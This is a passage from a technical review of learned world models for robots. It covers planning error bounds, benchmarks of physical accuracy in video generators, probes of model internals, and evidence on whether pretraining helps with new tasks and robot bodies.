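As a rule of thumb, δ should be no larger than the tolerated percentage divided by the number of steps. This follows from a simpler and slightly stricter condition in the same paper, h < √(ε/δ).

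A small example reaches the limit exactly. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for each step it holds a cup. Gripping the handle never fails, while gripping the rim fails with probability 1/81 at each step, but the model swaps these two probabilities. At an effective horizon of 10, the handle grip has a value of 10 and the rim grip 9, so a planner that relies on the model chooses the rim and loses 1. At a horizon of 100, the values are 100 and 45. The model's one-step error is the same in both cases, but the loss grows from 10 to 55 per cent of the handle grip's value.

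The real loss can exceed the tolerance ε, because a reversal counts only if the two policies' values differ by more than ε in both the world and the model. For example, the model might give both grips a failure probability of 1/81 when one never fails and the other fails with probability 2/81. At a horizon of 10 the real values are 10 and 8.2, but the planner could choose either grip. Lobel and Parr show that optimising in the model can lose up to twice the value error, which here is 20 per cent of the maximum.

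Current models can guide planning only over short distances. Researchers measure this by how well the models rank actions, not by δ. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested whether models could tell an expert's next five actions from 100 random alternatives by predicting their outcomes. The models did so reliably only when the target was five to ten control steps away, which is a second or less at 10 Hz.

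Good one-step accuracy may not extend this range. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) compared three versions of a model used to steer a point through two rooms. Their one-step errors differed by up to a factor of seven. The more accurate versions planned better for nearby goals, but for distant goals, the two most accurate versions finished farther from the goal than random actions would have. This was one toy task with a single training run per version, so it shows only that lower one-step error can fail to improve planning.

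Engineers can shorten the horizon to stay within the limit, but a planner that looks one second ahead cannot account for a collision in the third second. Many systems therefore add a learned estimate of the reward after the rollout ends. That estimate also has errors, and the planner relies on it more when the rollout is short. For this reason, *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) argues for long rollouts that stop when the model's uncertainty passes a threshold. Like a shorter horizon, hierarchical planning reduces the number of predictions, because it chooses among a few large steps before filling in the small ones.

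### Certifying a model for every task

The same safe horizon can apply to different tasks because δ depends only on the dynamics. An engineer who knew δ for a kitchen robot's model could use the same limit for lifting cups, loading the dishwasher and any later task with rewards between 0 and 1. A model like MuZero's, which keeps only the information needed for one reward, would usually have a large δ even if it played well.

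Rewards outside that range need rescaling, which matters for safety. Suppose each good step adds 1 point and an injury subtracts 1,000. At a horizon of 10 steps, a tolerance of 10 per cent then allows a reversal of about 1,000 points. That is as much as the penalty for one injury, while ten perfect steps add only 10 points.

The greater difficulty is finding δ, the model's largest error over all situations, including those nobody recorded. A test set gives the average error over recorded situations. A model with an average error of 0.1 per cent over 10,000 test cases could be completely wrong in ten of them. Even for a recorded situation, one outcome isn't enough to determine the true probabilities. If the cup slipped once, the chance of a slip could have been 1 per cent or 50 per cent.

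Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, give a formula for how many trials would be enough to bound the worst-case error. For a toy world with 1,000 states and 10 actions, the formula gives about 2.3 million trials of every action in every state to get within 1.2 per cent of the true probabilities everywhere, with 95 per cent confidence. That is 23 billion trials in total, which would take more than 70 years at ten a second. Knowing that each action can lead to only a few states would greatly reduce the number, but a robot with a camera faces far more than 1,000 states.

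Testing the model on its original task doesn't solve this either. Wang and colleagues kept the same simulated world but changed what a coloured marker meant. In the first task the marker was irrelevant, so errors in predicting it did no harm. In the second it showed which of two goals was correct, and the wrong goal became a hazard that ended the attempt. Models with the same total error ranked in a different order on the second task. A test that weights errors by their importance to the old task would therefore weight them wrongly for the new one.

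### How far the worst case is from practice

Bhamidipaty and colleagues' results apply to worlds with a finite number of states and actions. Positions and forces are continuous, and for them δ can be far too strict. If a cup always ends up in one place and the model always predicts a place one millimetre away, the model puts all its probability on the wrong outcome and δ is 1, the worst possible score. Zhu and colleagues give an example in which δ is 1 but the model values every policy correctly. For continuous motion, the bound based on L is more informative, as long as small differences stay small and no contact interrupts the motion.

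Even in finite worlds, the guarantee is usually loose. Bhamidipaty and colleagues checked it on small examples with an effective horizon of 10 steps, comparing policies that used the same mix of two actions in every state. With δ at 0.64, the formula allowed reversals of up to 8.52, but the largest actual reversal was 4.35. With δ at 0.81, the formula allowed up to 8.79, but the largest was 0.66. In another example, blending the true dynamics with 30 per cent random movement gave a δ of 0.14 but no reversals. A model that exceeds the guarantee's limit may therefore still be safe to plan with, though the guarantee can't show that it is.

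Practical training also visits only a tiny fraction of all possible policies. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound that accounts for this by averaging the one-step error over the states a policy visits, giving each error more weight when future reward depends heavily on the outcome. A new policy is guaranteed to beat the old one if its predicted advantage is larger than the sum of the two policies' error bounds. A rough model can therefore be enough to confirm a large improvement, but choosing between two nearly equal policies requires a very accurate model.

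This helps most when the new policy stays close to behaviour the data cover. *Deep SPI* (2025) proves that, in finite worlds, a policy keeps improving if each update can change it only by a limited amount, and extends the approach to training in world models. But switching from lifting cups to pushing them changes the policy a lot, and the bound then depends on the model's errors in states that the lifting data never covered.

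## Do models trained on video learn physics?

A model might do equally well on ordinary test videos whether it had learned a general physical law or only how to reproduce familiar-looking motion. Only a model that had learned the law would also be accurate in states that its training data never covered.

Suppose a network has trained on thousands of clips of cups sliding along a table. Friction stops a cup after a distance of

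v² / (2μg)

where v is the cup's starting speed, μ describes the grip between cup and table, and g is the strength of gravity. The formula covers cases that the clips may not. A cup pushed twice as fast should slide four times as far. A full cup should stop in the same place as an empty one that started at the same speed, because the formula doesn't include mass. A network that reproduces the nearest clip would predict the familiar pushes well and get the fast one wrong. Tests that can tell the two kinds of model apart therefore use masses, speeds or interventions that were absent from training.

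### Early tests and current scores

Physics-IQ, from 2025, was one of the first benchmarks to compare generated video with recordings of real experiments. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, describe its 66 experiments, which cover solid objects, fluids, heat, light and magnetism. In one, a tennis ball rolls into a rubber duck. A video generator receives a written description and either a single image or the first three seconds of footage, and must generate the next five seconds. The score depends on where, when and how strongly things move, and on how closely the pixels match. A second recording of each experiment sets the maximum score, because no experiment comes out exactly the same twice. The main finding was that how realistic a video looked had little to do with how physically accurate it was.

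Rädsch and colleagues found that 69 of the benchmark's 198 test videos had unclear descriptions and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. When they corrected these faults and revised the scoring, the ranking of six video generators changed considerably. Wan 2.2, an open model, dropped from first to third, partly because the irrelevant movement had raised its original score.

*World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) lists scores on the corrected benchmark as of September 2026. A score of 100 means that a generated video matched the recording as well as the second take did. Starting from a single image, NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Super scored 42.7, MiniMax H3 39.8 and OpenAI's Sora 2 26.5. Cosmos 3 Super scored 48.0 when given the opening footage. The paper also reports that giving the smaller Cosmos 3 Nano a forecast from a separate predictive model of the V-JEPA family raised its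 score from 37.3 to 43.6, slightly above that of a model four times its size.

Other early tests, modelled on experiments with infants, check whether a network can distinguish possible events from impossible ones. In the IntPhys dataset, an object vanishes, a cube turns into a cone, or a moving object abruptly reverses. Garrido and colleagues reported in 2025 that V-JEPA was sensitive to such violations. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of V-JEPA 2, and the best of them identified the impossible video about 85 to 95 per cent of the time. But a vanishing ball is impossible whatever its mass or speed, so a network can pass this test without being able to predict how far a pushed cup will slide.

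### Testing pairs of objects

Generated videos are hard to check against equations because nobody knows how many metres a pixel represents or how heavy the objects are meant to be. *Principia* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi et al., 2026) avoids this problem by putting two objects in each scene. For example, two blocks of different mass sliding down identical ramps should reach the bottom together, whatever the scale or frame rate.

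The benchmark has 529 scenes, made from 401 real recordings and edited versions of them. Each generator receives the first frame and a description. For most of the tests, a physical law defines two quantities, a and b, that should be equal, and the score is:

1 − |a − b| / (|a| + |b|)

If one block takes 1 second and the other 1.5, the score is 0.8. A score of 0.42 means one quantity is almost four times the other. For projectiles and collisions, the score is the share of scenes in which the distances are in the right order.

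| Test | What should happen | Best of six generators | Wan 2.2, 5 billion parameters | Wan 2.2, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | Blocks of different mass arrive together | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Rolling | A hollow cylinder takes longer than a solid one, by a fixed ratio | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Pendulum | Period grows with the square root of length | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Free fall | Height grows with the square of time | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
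| Bouncing | Balls rebound to the same fraction of their drop height | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Spring | Stretch is proportional to mass | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Projectile | The ball launched from higher up lands farther away | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Collision | A faster ball pushes a block farther, and a heavier block moves less | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

The larger Wan 2.2 had the highest average, 0.419, although all six generators scored around 0.8 on VBench, a standard test of visual quality. Larger models did not always do better. The larger version of Cosmos 2.5 did better than the smaller one on friction but worse on bouncing.

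These scores probably understate what the generators learned about motion. Random guessing would put two distances in the right order half the time, so a score of 0.07 for collisions suggests that most clips failed in some cruder way. Thozhiyoor and colleagues removed clips that showed the wrong kind of motion, such as a dropped object that didn't fall, but acknowledge that they could not automatically distinguish missing or deformed objects from real violations of physics.

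*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu et al., 2026) extended this kind of measurement to 40 tasks, including optics, fluids and melting. The best of eight video generators, Seedance 2.5, scored 57.8 out of 100. All eight scored above 93 on a task in which water settles to the same level in connected vessels. On free fall they averaged 26.6, although every clip passed the check that the ball remained visible and moved continuously. None earned any points for physics on a task in which a block of ice with a stone inside melts in water. The generators tended to score highest on tasks that can be judged from a still picture of the end state. Measurement error is unlikely to explain the low scores, since animations that Gao and colleagues programmed to obey the laws of physics averaged 97.5 for physics.

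### A lamp in an earthquake

These benchmarks show how generators behave as released, but not whether they could learn a physical law from suitable video. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with an object hanging from a ceiling that shakes in an earthquake. The study fine-tuned six video generators on 5,206 simulated clips of hanging lamps. The training objective was only to match the video, with no physical equation. Before fine-tuning, none of the six produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases.

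The simulated object obeys:

θ″ + 2ζωθ′ + ω² sin θ = −(u″/L) cos θ

θ is the angle of the swing, u is the position of the ceiling and L is the effective length of the pendulum. ω is its natural frequency, ζ sets how quickly the swing dies away, and each prime mark means a rate of change. For small angles, sin θ is almost equal to θ, so a simpler, linear equation describes most of the motion. A model could therefore score well overall while getting the rest of the law wrong. Li and colleagues tested the law in three parts, each mattering less in small swings than the one before.

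| Part of the law | What the object should do | Size in the training clips, relative to the swing | Generators that reproduced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resonance | Swing most when the ceiling shakes at the pendulum's natural rhythm | 100% | 6 of 6 |
| Arc | Rise at both ends of the swing, because the rod has a fixed length | 5.8% | 5 of 6 |
| Softening | Take longer over wide swings than narrow ones | 0.74% | 5 of 6 |

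The percentages compare squared distances. Softening is subtle, since a swing of 60 degrees takes only 7.1 per cent longer than one of 10 degrees. To test for it, Li and colleagues stopped the shaking, showed each generator two seconds of a true swing and measured the rhythm of what followed. They repeated the test with two seconds of a false swing whose rhythm did not depend on its width. The softening mostly remained, so the generators were not just copying the rhythm they were shown.

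The generators also responded to interventions unlike anything in training. Li and colleagues tested 63 variations in which they halved, replaced or stopped the shaking halfway through a clip. Wan 2.2 followed 60 of the variations accurately, four other generators followed between 53 and 63, and the weakest, SANA, followed 27. The training pendulums had effective lengths of 0.81 to 1.51 metres, but Wan 2.2 also gave pendulums of 0.70 and 1.76 metres roughly the right rhythm. The lengths implied by the rhythm had a median error of at most 6.3 per cent, while the nearest training lengths were at least 14 per cent away.

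Li and colleagues also trained two networks with no video pretraining on the same lamp clips. Both predicted ordinary cases about twice as accurately as Wan 2.2 and reproduced the softening when given two seconds of video. But when they had to start from a single image of a lamp at 45 or 60 degrees, neither could keep the lamp's shape. Given three hanging objects, both merged them into one in the centre of the picture, where the lamp was in every training clip. All six pretrained generators kept the objects separate. Pretraining on broad video therefore seems to have helped with unfamiliar scenes, even though it made the generators no more accurate on familiar ones.

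A video generator can learn a physical law and still fail to apply it in a prediction. When Li and colleagues gave the generators a single image of an object at rest at 60 degrees, only Wan 2.2 reliably made it swing with roughly the right rhythm, and only in three of four sets of runs. Hunyuan and Helios left the object motionless in mid-air in all 40 attempts each, yet both reproduced the swing when given two seconds of video. A single image shows position but not speed, and these generators apparently could not infer that an object in such an unusual position was about to fall.

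Collisions were harder to learn than swings. Li and colleagues trained another version of Wan 2.2 to also predict a block rocking on a shaking floor. A real block loses speed each time it hits the floor, but the model predicted only 31 per cent of that speed loss. The generator's compressed code could represent the full loss, so the error came from the prediction. Li and colleagues suggest that impacts are hard to learn because they are brief, whereas softening affects every swing.

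The results are strong evidence that video generators can learn a physical law, including parts of it that are rare in the training data, but weaker evidence about generators as released. Without fine-tuning on thousands of pendulums, Wan 2.2 scored only 0.52 on Principia's pendulum test.

### Where physical quantities appear inside a model

A physics simulator stores an object's speed and direction once and uses them for every calculation. If video models did the same, engineers could read those values, check them and reuse them in new tasks. Joseph and colleagues looked for such variables in V-JEPA 2 and in VideoMAE-v2, a network trained to fill in missing parts of videos. Both are encoders and do not generate video. At each layer, the researchers trained a simple classifier or regression to recover a physical quantity from the network's activity.

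The speed and acceleration of a simulated ball could be recovered from the video encoder's earliest layers, but its direction only from about a third of the way through. At the same depth, accuracy at separating possible from impossible videos rose sharply from near 50 per cent, or chance. It peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the output. Engineers who freeze such an encoder and build on its final layer may therefore lose some of the physical information it contains.

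Although the two abilities appeared together, they used largely separate parts of the model's internal representation. Only 7 to 13 per cent of the information that separated possible from impossible videos overlapped with the information about direction, and less than 3 per cent overlapped with the information about speed, about what chance would produce. The abilities did share some parts of the network. When Joseph and colleagues suppressed the parts that compare nearby moments, accuracy on impossible events fell from 78 to 52 per cent, while accuracy at recognising still images fell only from 34 to 30 per cent.

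The encoders spread direction across dozens of dimensions of the code. Changing one of these dimensions barely affected the direction the researchers could read out, but changing all of them together moved it to within half a degree of a chosen value. Joseph and colleagues conclude that these encoders use scattered, task-specific representations instead of a compact set of physical variables.

Good performance on one physical task therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can reuse the same knowledge for another. A model with a scattered code can still make accurate predictions. The study covered only encoders and simple motion, without forces or contact, and the generators that Li and colleagues tested may work differently.

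### Does better physics help a robot?

A planner only has to rank actions correctly, so a robot might benefit from predictions even if they break physical laws. To test this, researchers have to let an agent act on the predictions and count how often it succeeds. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) did this in simulation with four tasks: recognising a partly hidden object, finding the place shown in a photograph, answering questions about a building, and moving objects with a robot arm. A base policy proposed several plans, and the agent used a world model to choose among them.

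In the tests below, the base policy was a vision-language model (VLM), a network that answers questions about images. "Action data" means extra training on recordings of movements and the views that followed. The figures are success rates:

| World model | Recognition | Navigation | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 35.4% | 44.5% |
| SVD (1.5 billion parameters) as released | 57.7% | 40.3% | 44.0% |
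| SVD with action data | 61.0% | 43.1% | 46.5% |
| Wan 2.2 (14 billion) as released | 59.5% | 43.1% | not reported |
| Wan 2.2 with action data | 62.4% | 46.5% | not reported |

After training on action data, the small, older SVD did slightly better at recognition than the released version of the much larger Wan 2.2, and equalled it at navigation. Success also rose as the amount of action data grew from 400 to 80,000 examples. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such data matter more than a better video generator. But the highest recognition score, 64.8 per cent, came from Runway Gen4, a commercial generator that received only written instructions and no action data.

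Zhang and colleagues also found that controllability predicted success better than visual quality did. They measured controllability by how closely the predicted views matched the real ones after each movement. The finding means that an attractive video of the wrong movement is little use for planning. It does not mean that accuracy is unimportant, because the controllability measure depends on both following the commanded movement and predicting the resulting view accurately.

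Recognition and navigation depend mainly on how a scene looks from a new position, which requires geometry but little knowledge of forces. The robot arm had to deal with contact, and the best model added only 2 percentage points there, or four successes in 200 attempts, which could easily be chance. A weaker base policy improved much more with the same model, from 24.0 to 44.7 per cent, but this only brought it level with the VLM alone.

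*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 models, mainly on two-armed robots. It averaged 16 measures of video quality, some of which covered physics and control, into one score. This score had a correlation of 0.825 with human ratings, 0.600 with the usefulness of the generated video as training data for robot policies, and 0.360 with success at planning. The paper reported the training-data and planning results for only six models and two tasks, too few to distinguish either of those correlations from zero.

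A policy trained on real data adjusted a bottle in 77 per cent of attempts and rang a bell in 66 per cent. When the world models planned the actions themselves, the best success rates were 20 per cent for the bottle and 35 per cent for the bell. The models were uneven as sources of training data. A policy trained on video from one model, WoW, succeeded 45 per cent of the time with the bottle and 71 per cent with the bell, where it did better than the policy trained on real data.

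CtrlWorld, which receives the robot's actions, gave policy evaluations that correlated strongly with the simulator's, although it overestimated success rates. It also produced the most accurate arm movements of the 14 models, scoring 0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Google's Veo 3.1 scored 0.12, but it received only a written instruction, which did not specify the exact path. Veo got the highest mark for realistic contact between robot and object, but a VLM gave that mark, and VLMs are poor judges of physics. In Principia, the best of four VLMs identified violations correctly only 66 per cent of the time, when guessing would give about 50.

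### How much physics is enough?

This evidence could mean that robots can manage with partial, local physics. A robot that replans after every movement needs to predict only a second or so ahead, and its camera supplies the recent history that most of Li and colleagues' generators needed. In their tests, replacing generated history with true frames removed 61 to 76 per cent of the later position error in the hanging object. An engineer can also fine-tune a model on the objects and movements of one workplace, where it doesn't matter whether the model could handle a pendulum twice as long. This view is reasonable for sorting cups or finding a room, and the gains in navigation support it.

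On the other reading, failures outside familiar conditions matter more because they are the most likely to hurt someone. If a load hanging from a crane gets caught at a steep angle and then comes free, a model that predicts it will stay still could lead a planner to send a robot underneath. A model that underestimates impacts will be least accurate when a person or machine is hit. Zhang and colleagues also report that in unfamiliar surroundings, video models may produce a plausible scene from their earlier training instead of following the commanded action. If such errors were rare, they would barely change a success rate averaged over ordinary attempts.

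The first reading therefore applies where people can keep conditions close to the training data and mistakes do little harm. Neither is guaranteed when a robot works around people, and existing benchmarks provide little evidence about that situation. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 160 benchmarks for robots and world models. Only four turned predictions into actions and measured the result, and almost none tested whether a model could predict what would have happened if the robot had acted differently.

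## Does pretraining help with new tasks and new robots?

Pretraining is worth doing if a pretrained system does better on a new task, or learns it faster, than a system that wasn't pretrained. The cleanest test gives both systems the same training on the new task, so that they differ only in whether they were pretrained. Few robot studies run this test. Some compare a pretrained system with an entirely different one, and others compare two kinds of pretraining without including a system that had none.

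The studies also produce the final policy in different ways. Some use RL, some plan with the world model, and the largest robot studies use *imitation*, which trains a network to copy the actions in demonstrations. Imitation involves no reward or trial and error, so its results are only indirect evidence about RL.

### RL from a pretrained world model

Zhao, Scannell and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist World Model Pre-Training for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, tested RL on 72 simulated tasks in which the agent sees only camera images. In 50 tasks a robot arm handles objects, and in the other 22 a robot has to move its body around. Their method, WPT, first trains a world model on 60,000 recorded attempts from six robot bodies, with actions but no rewards. If a body takes fewer commands than the others, WPT fills the unused command inputs with zeros, so one network can serve several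 bodies. Zhao and colleagues trained one world model for the arm tasks and another for locomotion.

The agent then practises each task separately. It learns to predict that task's reward and trains its policy by RL on imagined rollouts, while the world model keeps learning. After 150,000 steps, WPT's overall score was about 35 per cent higher than that of two methods that learn from scratch, DrQ-v2 and DreamerV3. Those methods needed 500,000 steps in locomotion and a million in the arm tasks to reach the same level. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk forward within 100 attempts, while learning from scratch took 10 to 30 times as many.

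Pretraining the world model alone was often not enough. It helped when the recordings were varied, as in locomotion, but failed on the arm tasks, where they covered a narrower range. Zhao and colleagues attribute the failures to early practice, when an agent facing a hard task keeps visiting the same few states. Its imagined rollouts start from those states and rarely reach a reward. Its reward predictor is trained only on those states, so it gives wrong scores to other states that the world model can still generate. Further training on such narrow data also makes the world model lose what it learned before, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*.

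WPT addresses this by continuing to use the old recordings. It retrieves those whose first image resembles the new task, mixes them into training and starts some imagined rollouts from them. It also trains a second policy to imitate them, and this policy controls the robot for part of some practice attempts. WPT's full advantage therefore comes only partly from the pretrained world model, with the rest coming from reusing and imitating the recordings.

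The tasks also varied in how new they were. The arm recordings came from agents that had already learned the same 50 tasks, with random noise added to their actions, so only the rewards were missing. The locomotion recordings came from curiosity-driven agents that had no task, so the locomotion results are better evidence about new tasks. In one locomotion test, a four-legged robot learned six skills in turn, from standing to fast rolling. PackNet, a method that preserves parts of the old policy, achieved about 20 to 60 per cent of WPT's return. This fits the idea that dynamics are easier to reuse than policies, although WPT also had the exploratory recordings to learn from.

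### One agent for hundreds of tasks

TD-MPC2 is an RL agent that learns a world model and uses it to plan a few steps ahead before each action. Its successor, Newt, trains one world model on hundreds of tasks, including locomotion, object handling and simple video games, and receives a written instruction for each task.

These agents could owe their success to planning, or just to the internal code they develop by learning to predict. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the two by testing MR.Q, an RL agent that learns to predict the next code, the reward and the end of an attempt, but uses these predictions only to train its encoder. MR.Q doesn't plan when it acts or train on imagined rollouts.

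On 200 tasks, MR.Q learned faster than Newt, and the two finished with similar scores. Obando-Ceron and colleagues then used RL to fine-tune both agents on each of 28 tasks that neither had trained on. Before fine-tuning, MR.Q averaged 0.13 and Newt 0.09. After 200,000 steps, MR.Q averaged 0.62 and Newt 0.55, and MR.Q scored higher on 17 of the 28 tasks.

This comparison is between two pretrained agents, so it doesn't show how much either gained from pretraining. It may also understate how well Newt can do, because the initial training lasted 10 million steps, while earlier work with Newt used 100 million. TD3, a plain RL algorithm that doesn't learn to predict, matched or beat Newt in all four groups of tasks where it was tested, which suggests that Newt does poorly with so little data. But MR.Q beat TD3 in three of those groups, so learning to predict seems useful even to an agent that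 never plans. Such an agent can't handle a new reward by planning, though, so it has to practise first.

### Negative transfer

Training a model on several tasks together can make it worse at one of them than training on that task alone. Researchers call this *negative transfer*. Kim (2026) measured it in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models for Atari*. Using about two hours of play from each of 26 Atari games, Kim trained a separate world model for each game and a single model for all of them.

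The single-game models consistently predicted better than a model of the same size trained on all 26 games. The multi-game model has to divide its parameters among 26 sets of rules, and learning how the ball bounces in Pong does little to help it predict how the ghosts move in Ms. Pac-Man.

Sharing one model across games did reduce the risk that enlarging it would worsen its predictions. When Kim increased the single-game models from about 6 million to 300 million parameters, the largest ones predicted worse than medium-sized ones in six games because they had memorised their small datasets. Larger models predicted better in 12 games, size soon stopped mattering in another six, and errors rose before falling again in two. Once the shared model was large enough to fit its training data, enlarging it further, up to about 1.2 billion parameters, improved its predictions or left them unchanged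 in every game. The variety of games seems to have prevented the memorising.

Kim also trained policies by RL inside the world models. The policies' median score was 77 per cent of the way from random play to the expert policy that supplied the data. Kim trained each policy inside a single-game model, so the study doesn't show whether the shared model's larger errors would have harmed a policy.

Another way to limit negative transfer is to share only part of the network, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues do in *Mixture-of-World Models*. Their agent has a common core, separate modules for different kinds of images, and "experts", which are subnetworks that serve particular tasks. The method groups tasks by how they change the parameters during training. After RL on the same 26 Atari games, this one agent averaged 110.4 per cent of a human player's score, while a set of 26 separate agents averaged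 114.2 per cent with twice as many parameters. Because the shared agent learned all 26 games together, its score is evidence about sharing a model among known tasks but gives little evidence about starting a new one.

### A value model that lost its lead

Starting from a pretrained model can also help at first and hinder progress later. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) worked with π0.5, a VLA that already succeeded in about 30 per cent of simulated attempts to pick up household objects. They left the VLA unchanged and used RL to train a separate value model. At each decision, the VLA generated 32 short sequences of actions, and the robot carried out the one with the highest predicted value.

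One value model was pretrained on 64 picking tasks, and another started with random parameters. Both then learned from practice with scenes or objects absent from pretraining. The pretrained model began with a much higher success rate. After one more round of practice, with 20 attempts per task, the model that started with random parameters had caught up, and it stayed ahead from then on.

Conditions favored reuse, since the VLA was frozen and every task was to pick something up. Korniak and colleagues suggest that the pretrained network may have lost some of its *plasticity*, the ability to keep learning after long training, but did not establish the cause. The result concerns a value model in simulation and may not apply to a world model. It does show that early success on a new task can be a poor guide to final success.

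### A2World and 2.1 million robot recordings

The largest controlled test of pretraining on robot actions is A2World, which Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Learning Transferable Dynamics Priors from Action to World Modeling*. They took a version of NVIDIA's Cosmos, a video generator trained on general video, and trained it further on about 2.1 million recordings from more than 20 robot bodies. Nearly half of the recordings came from the AgiBot collection, and another 630,000 came from the synthetic dataset InternData-A1.

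A2World receives the current camera images and the next 20 actions, and predicts the next 20 frames from every camera at once. To combine data from different robots, its developers wrote all actions in one format, with seven numbers for each of two arms that describe the hand's movement and the gripper's state. For a robot with one arm, the second set of numbers is zero. The model received no written instructions during this training, so only the actions indicated what the robot would do next.

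They then turned the model into a policy that takes an image and an instruction and predicts future video and actions together. They trained it to imitate demonstrations from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of robot-arm tasks, without RL. To isolate the effect of pretraining, they trained the same kind of policy from other starting points, including the generic video model and a model trained on the same robot recordings but with written instructions in place of actions.

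The main test was LIBERO-Plus Spatial, which alters the scenes after training. The figures are success rates in per cent:

| What changed | Generic video model | Robot video with instructions | Robot video with actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 83.3 | 89.9 | 88.0 |
| Camera | 53.2 | 73.1 | 74.2 |
| Wording of the instruction | 90.5 | 93.3 | 100.0 |
| Lighting | 96.6 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| Layout | 89.9 | 94.0 | 94.5 |
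| Starting position | 77.1 | 92.9 | 93.1 |
| Added noise | 74.1 | 60.7 | 80.9 |
| All altered scenes | 80.2 | 85.8 | 88.5 |
| Ordinary LIBERO | 97.0 | 97.4 | 98.6 |

Pretraining on robot data clearly helped with altered scenes. Of the 8.3-point gain, 5.6 points came from pretraining on robot video with instructions and another 2.7 from conditioning on actions instead of instructions. Actions helped mostly with two kinds of change, reworded instructions and added noise. For the other five, the two kinds of pretraining scored within two points of each other. If action-conditioned training had mainly improved the policy's knowledge of dynamics, its advantage would more likely have appeared when the layout or starting position changed.

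Huang and colleagues also pretrained the model directly on its later task, predicting video and actions from instructions. The resulting policy succeeded in 88.6 per cent of the altered scenes, about the same as the policy that started from the action-conditioned model. The advantage of the action-conditioned model is that its weights can also be turned into a simulator for testing policies.

The benefit of action labels is easier to see in that simulator. One measure of its error is the difference between the apparent motion in the predicted video and the real motion. On recordings from a real two-armed robot, this error was 0.80 for the generic video model, 0.93 after pretraining with instructions and 0.72 after pretraining with actions. This is probably because many movements can satisfy "pick up the box", while a list of exact movements largely determines the next frames. On simulated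 LIBERO recordings, however, the two kinds of pretraining gave almost equal errors, 0.353 and 0.350.

How much pretraining helps also depends on the rest of the system, and the fine-tuning method can matter as much as pretraining on two million robot recordings. Cosmos Policy, another imitation policy that starts from a generic video model, succeeded in 85.6 per cent of the same altered scenes. It beat A2World's own policy with a generic start by 5.4 points and did about as well as the version pretrained with instructions.

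A2World had a higher overall success rate than π0.5 and another recent system on five real-robot tasks, such as inserting a memory module and putting a chain in a box. Its lead was largest on the harder tasks. Those systems differ from A2World in much more than pretraining, so these results can't show how much pretraining contributed.

### More hours of video

*SWAM*, by Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), includes a condition with no pretraining on robot data. Its model, which starts from the video generator Wan 2.2, also predicts video and actions together and learns its final policy by imitation. The researchers collected about 47,000 hours of recordings, made up of general video, first-person video, robot data, and 15,000 hours of people moving objects with a handheld gripper. The gripper records its own movements, so these recordings include actions even though no robot was involved.

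After pretraining, the policy learned 50 simulated two-armed tasks from 50 demonstrations each, all in tidy scenes. The test scenes were either similar or had new backgrounds, clutter, lighting, table heights and camera positions:

| Extra pretraining | Success in tidy scenes | Success in altered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 34.6% |
| 20,000 steps on first-person and gripper video | 82.6% | 53.8% |
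| 75,000 steps on the same video | 85.7% | 59.6% |
| The same, then 25,000 steps on robot data | 88.1% | 61.5% |

Zhou and colleagues tested a policy on real robots that had to stack cups, fold towels and put a gift in a box, with unfamiliar objects or backgrounds. Without the extra pretraining, the policy failed in all 90 attempts. It succeeded in 33 per cent of attempts after pretraining on 22,500 hours of video, and in 49 per cent after 90,000 hours.

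Those hours include repeats. The first-person and gripper recordings total only about 26,000 hours, so by 90,000 hours the model had seen the collection about three and a half times. The trend therefore shows the benefit of training longer on a fixed collection, not of collecting more video. The real-robot figures are also noisy. SWAM's final model, pretrained on all four sources, succeeded in 40 per cent of a similar set of 90 attempts, less often than the model without robot data.

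Additional pretraining did not always help. When the researchers doubled the training on gripper recordings but left the first-person video unchanged, success in altered scenes fell from 53.8 to 51.2 per cent. Adding features from other pretrained image networks reduced success more, from 49.5 per cent to between 39.8 and 43.0 per cent, depending on the network. The researchers suspect that the policy came to rely on the appearance of the training scenes.

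### New robot bodies

A2World's common format works because it describes what a hand or gripper does, not the joints that produce the movement. Such a format is harder to design for robots with legs. *WestWorld*, by Wang, Kong and colleagues (2026), handles different robot bodies by using joint positions, speeds and commands instead of images. Its training data cover 80 simulated robot environments and nine datasets from real robot arms.

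When a model uses all the same parameters for very different robots, their training examples can push a parameter in opposite directions, which is one cause of negative transfer. WestWorld therefore contains several expert subnetworks and weights them according to the robot's recent motion. It also receives a tree describing how the robot's body parts connect, so it can apply what it learned from similar robots to a new one with a familiar structure.

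Wang and colleagues tested WestWorld's predictions for a two-legged walker, a one-legged hopper and a Franka arm in environments absent from pretraining. Its average errors on normalised sensor readings were 0.164, 0.137 and 0.077, compared with 0.201, 0.174 and 0.122 for the best competing model on each robot. For the arm, the best competitor was a group of small, simple networks, which beat two larger models that share all their parameters among robots. Wang and colleagues also report better planning on several robots and stable walking by a real four-legged Unitree Go1. These comparisons are mainly between different designs, so they are better evidence about how to pretrain for many robot bodies than about whether to pretrain at all.

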